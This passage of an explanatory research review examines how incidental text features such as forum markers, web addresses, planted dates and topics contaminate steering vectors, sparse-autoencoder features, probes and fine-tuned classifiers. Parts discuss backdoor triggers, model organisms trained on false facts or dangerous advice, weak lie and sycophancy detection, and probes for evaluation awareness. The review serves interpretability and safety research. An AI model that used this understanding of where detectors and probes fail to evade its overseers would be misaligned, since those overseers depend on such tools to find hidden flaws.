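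The topic and format tags steered the output, and so did the addresses, which changed what the model stated as fact as well as its style. Under the address of a medical news site, the model continued "Paris is known for" with a claim of 150 years of medical excellence and a list of discoveries that wrongly included insulin and X-rays. Under Reddit's address, it wrote about food, fashion, nightlife and cinema in a chatty tone.

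These samples came from a method that exaggerates the effect of a label. For each possible next token, the software computes the model's score with and without the label, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the score without the label. A strength of 1 gives the model's normal prediction with the label. Fan and colleagues tried higher strengths on the prompt "Julius Caesar was assassinated because", with a tag for a personal blog about fashion and beauty. At strength 1, the model generated text in which the killers feared Caesar's power, although it soon drifted to Roman clothing. In the generated text, the reason became his taste in makeup at strength 2 and his wearing too much jewellery at strength 4.

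At these strengths, the output is no longer a weighted average of real sources, so the ceiling from the forum example doesn't apply. Real fashion blogs, for example, probably don't blame the assassination on jewellery. A steering vector also adds a difference at a chosen strength, but to activations rather than output scores. A vector that represents "forum page" could therefore make a model ruder than the forums it learned from, so a very strong effect doesn't rule out source inference.

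Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that labels other than URLs can speed up training if they are detailed enough, such as a two-digit quality score instead of a single digit. They also tried putting the label after the document, so that the model had to predict it from the text. The model learned to predict the two-digit quality scores very accurately, which shows that a model can estimate a property of a whole document when trained to do so.

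Their probes for author, topic and quality did worse on the ordinary model than on models trained with labels. This does not necessarily contradict the result from the artificial grammars, because the probes read the activations at the 100th token (or the last token of shorter documents). By that point in the grammar study, the disadvantage of training with labels had mostly disappeared.

Fan and colleagues also found that the tokens in a web address that received the most attention were not the ones that helped, which matters to anyone trying to locate a marker's influence inside a model. Attention is the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and its weights show how much it draws on each. Within the address, a large share of the attention went to the opening "https://", which contains no information about the document. A model trained with only that part scored 46.6%, no better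 than the ordinary model's 46.7%. The site name alone gave 47.2%, and the full address gave 47.7%.

Developers now use source labels in much larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the company StepFun, describes a model of the same name with 196 billion parameters. Each training example began with a readable string giving its content type, language, domain and source. The developers included this string to reduce uncertainty about the text that follows. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model had to predict the string as well as the text. After that, the string remained but no longer counted towards the prediction error, because the developers assumed that the model had learned to use it.

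Castillo and colleagues keep the labels out of the text. In their model, a separate network reads a description of the next passage and passes it to the network that writes, but receives nothing back. A user can supply the description, so that the model doesn't have to infer it. Otherwise, the model predicts one from the text so far. The 3-billion-parameter version withstood prompts designed to undo the steering better than comparable open models did. This result is consistent with ordinary models being easy to manipulate because they infer the document type from context, but the new model also differs from them in architecture and training data.

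### A control over document type

A source marker can be a real control on a model's behaviour. Changing the web address in front of a question changed MeCo's answers, and the Wikipedia address made even an ordinary model's text less toxic. These markers control the kind of document the model writes, which affects many behaviours at once.

In the forum example, suppose that 30% of forum replies thank someone, compared with 1% of other texts. "Permalink" then raises the expected rate of thanks from 3.9% to about 26%, just as it raises the rate of insults from 0.49% to 3.4%. A researcher who counted only insults would report a hostility control, and one who counted only thanks would report a gratitude control, but both would have found the same control over whether the text continues like a forum page. Source inference may still count as a mechanism behind the insults, but "hostility" is the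 wrong name for it.

The effect may be weaker in chatbots. Most of the evidence comes from models that only continue text, and Gao and colleagues did not study models trained further to act as assistants. A chat's fixed format is already strong evidence about what kind of text comes next, so one stray "Permalink" might change little.

The word "Permalink" is easy to overlook when it appears under a thousand forum replies and the researcher looks only at their average. An address like en.wikipedia.org is much easier to notice, and researchers are unlikely to mistake it for a control on harmlessness because it makes obvious what the model is responding to.

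## How does a source marker get into a steering vector or a chosen feature?

Averaging the activations of a thousand forum replies cancels most of the differences between them and keeps what they share. In the forum example, this includes both bluntness and the word "Permalink", and subtracting the encyclopaedia average removes neither.

### The mean difference as a sum

Suppose that a text's activation at the chosen layer is a simple sum. It has a part common to all texts, a behaviour direction $B$ if the text shows the behaviour, a marker direction $M$ if the text contains the marker, and noise, meaning everything else about the text. Subtracting one set's mean from the other's removes the common part and leaves

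$$v = (\text{behaviour gap}) \times B + (\text{marker gap}) \times M + \text{noise}$$

Each gap is the share of texts with that property in one set minus the share in the other. The researcher's intention affects only how the texts are sorted into the two sets, so the marker enters the vector in the same way as the behaviour.

In an invented example, the behaviour direction has length 2 and the marker direction, at right angles to it, has length 10. Every text in one set shows the behaviour and no text in the other does, so the behaviour gap is 1. The marker appears in 90% of the first set and 10% of the second, so the marker gap is 0.8. Ignoring noise, the steering vector goes 2 units along the behaviour direction and 8 units along the marker direction, so its length is √68, or about 8.2.

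Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle. Here the vector's cosine with the behaviour direction is 2 divided by 8.2, or 0.24. The marker accounts for 64 of the 68 units of squared length, or about 94%. Most of the vector's push is therefore towards the marker, though the vector may still make the model blunter, and some of that effect may come from the behaviour direction.

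The marker's share depends on the gap, not on how common the marker is:

| Marker frequency in the two sets | Cosine with the behaviour | Marker's share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.24 | 94% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 55% and 45% | 0.89 | 20% |
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 0% |

If the marker appears equally often in both sets, its term therefore cancels completely, whether the rate is 50% or 90%. So the researcher doesn't have to delete the marker from every text.

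In a real model, the marker and behaviour directions may not be at right angles. If their cosine were 0.3, the vector in the 90% and 10% case would have a cosine of 0.50 with the behaviour direction instead of 0.24, even though the contrast set would be just as contaminated. A fairly high cosine can therefore come partly from the marker.

### More data of the same kind

Collecting more texts reduces the noise in the vector but not the marker's contribution. Suppose everything about a text other than the behaviour and the marker moves its activation by about 20 units in a random direction. The vector then contains roughly 2.8 units of noise with 100 texts in each set, and 0.3 with 10,000. If the marker is equally common in both sets, the extra texts raise the vector's cosine with the behaviour direction from about 0.58 to 0.99. If the marker appears in 90% of one set and 10% of the other,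 the cosine rises only from 0.23 to 0.24.

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, saw something similar in real models. They deliberately corrupted some of the pairs in contrast sets for six behaviours, such as power-seeking. Replacing pairs with examples of a different behaviour tilted the vector towards that behaviour, much as a marker would. Training on 8,068 pairs instead of 800 made the results vary less from run to run, but the corruption still had a meaningful effect.

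Other kinds of damage are less serious. According to the formula, swapping the two labels on 20% of pairs reduces every gap to 60% of its size, which shortens the vector without changing its direction. Anderson and colleagues found that swapped labels mostly shortened the vector, as did random strings of characters. A researcher can correct for a shorter vector by steering harder, but not for one that points the wrong way.

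Steering mostly survived corruption of up to 10–20% of the pairs, so a contaminated vector can pass the obvious test of whether it changes the intended behaviour. The corrupted vectors often strengthened the injected behaviour too, while scores on a small general-knowledge test barely changed. In a minority of cases with the two larger models, the injected examples did not strengthen that behaviour.

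The same study tested replacing the ordinary mean with robust means, which give less weight to points far from the centre. The best of these removed much of the effect of corruption, but it was less dependable when the two behaviours had similar directions, and in one such case it treated the good examples as the outliers. It probably wouldn't help with "Permalink", because when 90% of a set contains a marker, the marker is part of the centre and the texts without it are the outliers.

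### A planted topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a confounder gets into a steering vector. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. They grouped the training instructions into five topics and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of examples from a single topic.

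Each vector was the mean for the target concept minus the average of all the concepts' means. With the skewed dataset, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along the topic. The steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is strong evidence that the topic had caused the drop. This was a small test, and its confounder was a topic rather than page chrome, but the same arithmetic applies to any confounder.

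Deleting the topic direction requires knowing what it is, so Xenos and colleagues developed a method that works without topic labels. It keeps the directions along which activations vary for the target concept and discards those along which they vary more for the other concepts. On the skewed dataset, it scored 0.543, and its cosine similarity with the topic direction was only 0.071.

They also inspected some vectors with the logit lens, which passes a vector through the model's final output step and lists the tokens whose scores it raises most. For date-related programming in Qwen3-8B, the top tokens for the ordinary difference-of-means vector included "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". Those for their method's vector included code terms such as "datetime" and "strftime". They chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often ordinary vectors are this unrelated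 to their concept.

The method can miss source markers. It can filter out topic as a nuisance because topic also varies among the other concepts' texts. But if "Permalink" appears under every blunt text and nowhere else, the other concepts' texts don't vary along the marker's direction, and the method will keep it as part of bluntness.

### When the wrong answers share a label

The confounder can also be an answer label, as in the entailment task described earlier from *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. The researchers tried to repair a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, that kept answering "entailment". As a result, the model got nearly every entailment right and all 4,957 contradictions in one test set wrong.

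The paper built a vector by subtracting the mean activation for wrong answers from the mean for right answers. But all the right answers came from entailment problems, and almost all the wrong ones came from contradictions. The two groups therefore differed in their correct label about as much as they differed in whether the answers were right. The paper calls this the label-outcome confound.

At first the repair looked perfect. Added only on the types of problem that the model had been failing, the vector raised accuracy to 100%. The paper then applies an audit called cross-rule transfer:

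1. Find problems in the same task, with the same possible answers, on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
2. Add the vector on all of these problems.
3. Measure the drop in accuracy and count how many of the new errors use the label that the vector was supposed to restore.
4. Treat the vector as a label override if accuracy collapses and most of the errors use that label.

Steering with the vector reduced the model's accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on 500 entailment problems such as "Alice is a friend of Bob", therefore "Bob is a friend of Alice". The model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 of them. A vector that improved reasoning should not do this harm. A vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation instead of subtracting means, reduced accuracy to 44.2%. In the same test on more natural sentences, a vector built from the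 model's failures on that kind of text reduced accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4%.

Other checks support this diagnosis. Adding a constant to the score of one answer label, without changing the activations, produced the same accuracy as the vector on the original task and three others. Adding the vector only at the final answer token had the full effect, while adding it only as the model wrote its reasoning had none.

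Some of the paper's details are inconsistent. According to the text, no strength corrected the answers on contradictions without ruining those on entailments, but a table lists 100% accuracy on the source benchmark at three weaker strengths, apparently with the vector added on every problem. The paper's formula also implies that adding the vector should favour "entailment", but adding it produced "contradiction". Even if the table is right, it wouldn't necessarily support the claim about reasoning. If the model already leaned less strongly towards "entailment" on the contradictions than on the entailments, a small constant push towards "contradiction" could correct all the contradictions without changing the answers on entailments.

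The paper proposes three corrections but reports no results for them:

- Balance the right and wrong answers by class, so that the label term cancels.
- Remove from the vector the directions that raise the scores of the answer labels.
- Swap the labels in the problem templates, so that the logic of a problem no longer goes with one label.

Balancing by class is the simplest of these, but it would not have worked on this Llama model. The model got no contradictions right, so there was nothing to balance the correct entailments with.

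### Balanced sets that still gave biased results

The need for balance was already familiar when Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets with two chat models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). Most of the datasets contained questions about a persona or behaviour, with two answers labelled A and B. For each question, they took the activation at the letter for the answer that showed the behaviour and subtracted the activation at the letter for the other answer. They shuffled which answer was labelled A and which B, and did the same for "Yes" and "No", so that the vector would not just represent a letter or word.

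Steerability here is the rate at which the model's preference for the target answer rises as the vector's strength increases. In several datasets, the vector lowered that preference on almost half the questions.

Each arrangement was equally common in the training data, but the vector's effect still depended on which one a test question used. The vector worked better when the target answer was B on a dataset about accepting correction from humans, and when it was A on a dataset about whether the model knows it is a language model. Most datasets were easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". These factors explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

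There are at least two possible explanations for this, even though the formula predicts no letter term in a balanced set. The formula describes only what goes into the vector, and a model may respond to the same vector differently depending on the prompt. The formula's simple sum may also be wrong, because the behaviour direction may depend on whether the correct answer is A or B. The average of the two directions may then fit one kind of prompt better than the other. Tan and colleagues did not determine which explanation was correct. Balancing is still worth doing, but it only guarantees that the marker's average contribution cancels.

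Datasets that were more steerable in one model also tended to be more steerable in the other (a rank correlation of 0.769), although the models differed in size, architecture and training data. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This pattern would appear if the datasets contained confounders, but it would also appear if some behaviours were easier to steer than others.

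### Why good separation does not rule out a marker

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, later studied 36 datasets to find properties of the activations that predict whether a vector works. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations separated well along the line between their means.

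Bhattarai and Alhanai's best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two sets. Across 38 datasets and six models, the ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76.

To find out why, they created artificial activations in which they knew the true direction. The ratio correlated strongly with how closely the mean difference matched that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This does not guarantee that a well-separated contrast set gives the right direction, because every other feature in the artificial data varied at random in the same way in both sets. There was no confounder, so only noise could spoil the vector.

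In the earlier example, with 20 units of noise per text, the balanced set has a ratio of about 0.005. The set with the marker at 90% and 10% has a ratio of about 0.083, almost 18 times higher, but its vector has a cosine of only 0.24 with the behaviour, compared with 1 for the balanced set (ignoring noise in the vector itself). Choosing by separation would therefore favour the contaminated set. Choosing by agreement between pairs has the same weakness, because a marker that appears on the same side of most pairs makes their differences more alike.

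Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that other factors in a dataset can contaminate the direction, and that a third variable could cause both good separation and good steering. A source marker could be such a variable. They tested each vector on held-out questions from the same dataset, and those questions could have the same quirks as the training questions.

Different vectors can also steer the same behaviour. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours with seven kinds of prompt, and they worked about equally well even though they pointed in noticeably different directions. Each vector could contain some of the behaviour along with something specific to its prompt format, and a test of average performance would not distinguish the two.

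### Features ranked by mean difference

Researchers often choose SAE features in much the same way. They run two collections of text through the model, compare each feature's average activation, and keep the features with the largest differences. They often measure the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the difference in averages by the typical spread within the two collections.

This score tends to be high for markers because they are so consistent. Suppose one feature has strength 1 on any text containing "Permalink" and 0 on all others. If the marker is in 90% of one set and 10% of the other, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1 and the spread is 0.3, so d is about 2.7. Another feature responds to bluntness, and its strength varies more because people are blunt in many different ways. It averages 1.0 on blunt texts and 0.5 on polite ones, with a spread of 0.6, so its d is only about 0.8.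 The marker feature ranks well above it, and collecting more text of the same kind won't change the order.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features chosen this way. The texts with reasoning were worked maths solutions and answers to general questions with the reasoning written out. The texts without reasoning came from The Pile, so the two sets also differed in source and style. For each text, they recorded only a feature's highest activation at any token, so a single marker word could be enough to give a text a high score.

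They took the 100 top-ranked features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, although a stray "wait" or "let me" should have little effect on a feature that represents reasoning. That range includes small effects, and they classified each feature by the insertion method that affected it most. For large effects alone, the range was 23% to 66% in the 14 combinations reported in the main text.

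Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. For each feature, it wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the feature, and reworded reasoning text so that the feature would not activate. Ma and colleagues judged that none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The standard was strict, since a feature had to respond to reasoning however it was worded and ignore everything else. The model under study may still represent reasoning across many features, which the experiment did not test.

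Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour markers. Training penalises an SAE for each feature it uses, so the SAE drops features that would contribute very little. In their simplified version, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every component and sets the small ones to zero.

For example, suppose a marker contributes 3 units along one direction, while a behaviour contributes 10 units in total, spread at random over 400 directions. Each direction gets only about half a unit of the behaviour. If the penalty subtracts 1 unit from each direction, the marker keeps 2 units, but the behaviour keeps only about 1% of its squared length. The SAE's output now contains more of the marker than of the behaviour, although the behaviour was originally more than three times as large. The calculation assumes that the dictionary has no single direction for the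 behaviour. A real SAE might learn one, so Ma and colleagues use the theorem to motivate their experiments, not as proof of what SAEs do.

### Features that detect and features that promote

A high rank shows that a feature responds differently to the two collections, but not what amplifying it does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly reflect patterns in the text the model is reading, from output features, which mainly influence what the model writes next.

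For each feature, they used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the listed tokens became. They scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma models. Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the reverse.

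One feature in an early layer responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it after "She saw a" had no clear effect at moderate strength, but at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a late layer promoted the word "hair", and amplifying it at a suitable strength led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

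Choosing features by their output score improved steering. On AxBench, Arad and colleagues raised the score for SAE features to 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the benchmark's original paper. Only part of this gain came from selection, because their own runs without it scored 0.293 and 0.387. Selection therefore multiplied the score by about 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other.

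The "primary" feature suggests how a marker could be mistaken for a control on behaviour. Amplifying a feature that detects "Permalink" could make the model continue as if the word had just appeared, and on the web another forum post often follows it. The output score might not flag such a feature, because it measures only whether the favoured tokens become more likely. If those tokens were "Permalink" and "Reply", they might hardly appear in the output even as it became ruder.

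## How strongly can a small regularity in training data control a model?

Nobody has a complete list of the regularities in a scraped dataset, so it is hard to say how much any one of them affects a model. Researchers can get around this by planting a regularity themselves. If they add the same kind of string to the texts in one class and change nothing else, they know what the artifact is and can measure its effect on the model.

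### A date in a film review

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, planted strings in the data for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, task-specific dataset. One dataset was IMDB, which has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, each labelled positive or negative. They inserted a date such as "2014-09-25" at a random place in the reviews of only one class. They count a date as one token, although most models split it into several. Different reviews got different dates (Mateos Salles, 2026, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*), so the models learned to respond to dates in general rather than to one string.

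Most of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and very common way to fine-tune. A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix $W$ as it is and learns a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million numbers. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so training adjusts only 2,000 numbers, compared with 128,000 at rank 64. A higher rank lets the correction change the model's processing in more independent ways.

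The clearest result comes from rank 64, with a date in every training review of one class. Mateos Salles and colleagues then put a date in every test review, positive and negative alike, and counted the model's answers:

| Training data | Reviews called negative | Reviews called positive |
|---|---|---|
| No planted dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| A date in every negative review | 24,686 | 314 |
| A date in every positive review | 512 | 24,488 |

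The last two models differed only in which class had the dates, yet they must have given opposite answers on at least 24,174 of the 25,000 reviews. During training, the date predicted the label perfectly, so either model could get every answer right from the date alone. The contrast set in the forum example has the same flaw, because "Permalink" appears under every blunt text and no polite one.

### When only some of the texts have the marker

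Real markers are often less consistent, so Mateos Salles and colleagues also planted strings in only a quarter, half or three quarters of the texts in a class. They measured a model's reliance on the strings by subtracting its accuracy on clean texts from its accuracy on a test set with strings planted in the same way. A model that relies on the strings does better on that test set, because they appear only in the class they were tied to. In the smallest model, with one planted date per review, the gap was largest when at least half of the reviews in the class had a date.

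For a larger model with 335 million parameters, the gaps in percentage points were as follows, with strings planted in half of one class:

| Planted text | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Dates amounting to 10% of the text's tokens | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

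The gap grew with rank for a single country name or HTML tag, but not for a single date. When dates made up a tenth of the text, the gap shrank as rank rose. Mateos Salles suggests that a shortcut needs only one direction, which even rank 1 provides, while judging sentiment takes several. Under heavy planting, a higher rank would let the model learn sentiment as well. Mateos Salles presents this in the thesis as an explanation consistent with the results, not as a proof.

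These gaps have a small maximum, because strings in half of a class can correct at most half of that class. The maximum is 25 points of average accuracy with two classes and 10 points with five. The smallest model had a gap of 20.14 points on the film reviews at rank 1, so it gained most of the accuracy it could from the dates. On a question-answering dataset with five options, several small models had gaps of about 10 points, the maximum.

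A model that is already good at the task has even less to gain. If it misses 4% of positive reviews when they contain no date, planting dates in half of the positive reviews can raise its average accuracy by only one point, even if every date determines the answer. Llama-3-8B had gaps between 0.81 and 0.95 points, which could mean that the dates had little effect on its answers, or that they determined its answers but there were few mistakes left to correct. The same problem affects the claim that higher ranks make models more robust to heavy planting, since a higher-rank model may make fewer mistakes on clean reviews. Putting a date in every test review, as in the first experiment, is a much better test of control.

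The effect also occurs in larger models and without LoRA. A 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral had a gap of 12.3 points when half the examples in one class contained dates. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, gave gaps from 1.5 to 14.8 points in five models. Training the smallest model for 30,000 steps instead of 500 reduced its gap at rank 1 from 20.1 to 5.3 points.

In an experiment with images, a regularity had much less influence on a model when it had exceptions. Mateos Salles fine-tuned the image-processing half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to sort pictures into ten classes, and added a different patch to the pictures in each class. When every training picture had a patch, the model's accuracy was 77 to 89 points lower on clean pictures than on patched ones. When a quarter of the training pictures had no patch, the gap was 3 to 4 points.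 The model had to learn to recognise the objects to classify that quarter correctly, and could then recognise them in other clean pictures too.

Models do not always learn the shortcut. When Mateos Salles fine-tuned all of CLIP, patches made almost no difference, probably because each picture also had to match a caption that contained no patch. Another model, which answers questions about pictures, did not learn the shortcut when patches appeared only in the prompt's worked examples.

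### When two real properties compete

A regularity can be an ordinary topic rather than a foreign string. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Llama 3 8B Instruct learned to rate restaurant reviews from a dataset in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating, and it became less accurate on reviews where this pattern was reversed. When the intended property and the confounder are both meaningful, it isn't obvious which one the model will learn.

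Another group of researchers tested this systematically with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In one experiment, they trained it to answer X for code with Spanish text and Y for English prose. The label could depend on either the language or the kind of text, so they then tested the model on the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted these by language, so someone using this training data to build a code detector would have ended up with a model that detected Spanish instead.

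They repeated this for 663 pairs of properties drawn from a list of 37, including formal style, lying, writing in capitals and the presence of a planted word such as "walnut". They ran every pair twice, reversing how the two properties were matched the second time. Language models wrote most of the passages from shared lists of topics, so that the topic would not reveal the class.

To compare two properties, the researchers used log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. They averaged the log-odds over the two missing combinations, with positive values meaning that the model followed the first property. They found that they could give each property a single number, its feature strength, so that

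$$\text{margin of A over B} \approx \text{strength of A} - \text{strength of B}$$

A "feature" here is a property of the text, not a direction in a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has a strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts which feature wins, as with chess ratings. If language had a strength of 12 and code a strength of 5 (invented numbers), the margin of 7 would mean odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favour of language. When the researchers left out one pair and predicted its winner from the others, they were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuned models and 96.5% with probes.

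Language and leetspeak (text with digits in place of some letters) were among the strongest properties. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one case, the classifier had to separate emotional passages containing lies from calm, truthful ones. It then classed a calm passage about the tides with the truthful ones at odds of about 270 to 1, although every sentence in it was false.

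If the lies in a dataset also differ from the true statements in language or style, a lie detector trained on those examples will probably learn that difference instead. The researchers tried making the losing property in a pair more intense, for example by turning every sentence into a blatant lie. This changed the winner in only one of the probes' 663 contests. It had a larger effect on the fine-tuned models, shifting them by an average of 3.7 units of log-odds, enough to reverse many close contests but not the decisive ones.

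For probes, the result follows from the mean-difference formula. If the marker and the behaviour always occur together in the training data, a simple probe points roughly along $M + B$, the sum of their contributions to the activation. A text with the marker but not the behaviour differs from the midpoint between the classes by $(M - B)/2$, so its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(M - B)\cdot(M + B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|M|^2 - |B|^2\right)$$

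The overlap between the two directions cancels, so the longer contribution determines the probe's output. With the lengths from the earlier example, 10 for the marker and 2 for the behaviour, the score is 48 in the marker's favour. In the experiments, a property's influence on probes closely tracked how far it moved the average activation.

This was much less true of fine-tuned models. Planted words and strings influenced them far more than their effect on the average activation would suggest. The researchers could not establish why, but guessed that a fine-tuned model uses attention to pick out a cue that occurs only once. A single "Permalink" in a long post might therefore barely change the average activation across the post's tokens, while a model fine-tuned on the same posts could still depend on it.

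The same preferences affected what models wrote. The researchers trained a model to be, for example, cheerful on one class and gloomy on the other. In every pair where one property was clearly stronger, the model's behaviour followed the property that the classifier had used. The properties' relative strengths were also similar in other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

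Adding one of the missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the intended property, made the model correct on the other missing combination in 69% of pairs. This fix failed consistently when the unwanted property was much stronger, and most failures involved behaviours such as lying. Stating the intended property in the prompt usually helped fine-tuned models but not probes.

AI agents did much of the coding for these experiments, and the researchers did not review the code in detail. The lead researcher gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right, but thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The ranking as a whole is therefore more reliable than any single comparison in it.

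### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Safety researchers often build "model organisms", which are models fine-tuned to have a known flaw, such as a false belief or a habit of giving dangerous advice. They then test whether their tools can find the flaw. The fine-tuning documents usually share much more than the flaw, including their topic and layout.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that these shared properties affect the model even when it reads unrelated text. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so any consistent difference had to come from a change in the model.

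They then used each average difference as a steering vector on 20 everyday requests. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote something like the title and opening of a cake manual, and one trained on risky financial advice recommended taking more risk. Across the models, the steered text closely resembled the fine-tuning data in format and content.

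To check that this was more than a few striking examples, Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5 the results from 33 model organisms, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and asked it to work out what each had been trained on. When GPT-5 had the activation differences and could ask the model five questions, it identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. Without the differences, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

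A trace can come from what a model learned as well as from the format of its training data. One model was trained only on sequences of numbers that gave it a preference for cats, and its activation differences pointed to words such as "cat" and "kitty".

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant push towards baking reduces prediction error on all of them. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace direction with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested, while predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of them. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, predictions on web text got slightly worse, but no more than when the researchers replaced other directions.

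A before-and-after comparison can therefore go wrong in the same way as a contrast set. Suppose a researcher trains a model on articles containing a false fact, compares it with the original model, and finds a direction that makes the model state the false fact. The direction may mostly represent the type of article used in training, and the model may state the false fact because those articles contain it.

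Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a trace of fine-tuning that was almost purely about format. They compared the scores a model gave possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning, again on unrelated text, and grouped the tokens whose scores rose together. The model had trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in computer code. One group was about baking and another about programming, but a third consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capitals, such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION". These came from headings in the artificial training documents and had nothing to do with either set of facts.

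A control model can reveal this kind of mistake. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. For each model with a backdoor, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also showed up in the controls. For example, one method ranked the trigger near the top of its list of tokens, but ranked it just as high in a control, where the trigger did nothing. The method had found a string that was in the training data, which is useful to know but does not show that a backdoor exists.

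Findings from narrowly trained models may therefore not carry over to ordinary chatbots. Minder and colleagues found that broad training on chat data left little or no detectable trace. A tool that finds the flaw in a model organism may rely on a signal that is much weaker or absent in a model with more varied training, so it could succeed less often there than its results on model organisms suggest.

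As a remedy, they recommend mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, so that the documents no longer all share one topic. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents reduced the traces considerably, and adding 80,000 brought the steered text close to normal. But the models sometimes learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Mixing also doesn't remove the traces completely. Kocher and colleagues could still identify the subject of the fine-tuning at the same ratio, where the earlier method did much worse.

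### Planted regularities and natural ones

Planted regularities are cleaner than most regularities in real text, so these experiments show how large an effect can be, not how often it occurs. Mateos Salles and colleagues checked the original versions of their four datasets and found almost no single token that reliably predicted the label. They also tested only classification and left open how a planted token would affect a model that writes text.

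Even when a natural regularity predicts the label, a model may not use it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns in several datasets and kept those that were statistically linked to a label. It then used another model to edit texts to remove each pattern without changing the meaning, and checked whether a classifier's prediction changed. On sentence pairs labelled for entailment and contradiction, the older language model BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and a similar model, RoBERTa, relied on six. Neither model relied on any of the patterns in two sets of film reviews, including IMDB, where a planted date had been enough to decide nearly every answer.

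Benchmarks such as IMDB may not represent the contrast sets that researchers assemble themselves. All IMDB reviews come from one site, so positive and negative reviews share a page template. A contrast set taken from two sites, as in the forum example, can be very close to the planted case. None of these studies measured how common such sets are.

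## Which reported findings turned out to track format or punctuation?

A limited search of research preprints found no published case in which a reported control on a model's behaviour turned out to track words such as "Reply" or "Permalink", though one may exist. The closest known cases involve other incidental properties of text, such as the layout of exam questions or the full stop at the end of a passage. Researchers have focused most on exam layout because it affects whether they can tell when a model recognises a test.

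### Probes for evaluation awareness

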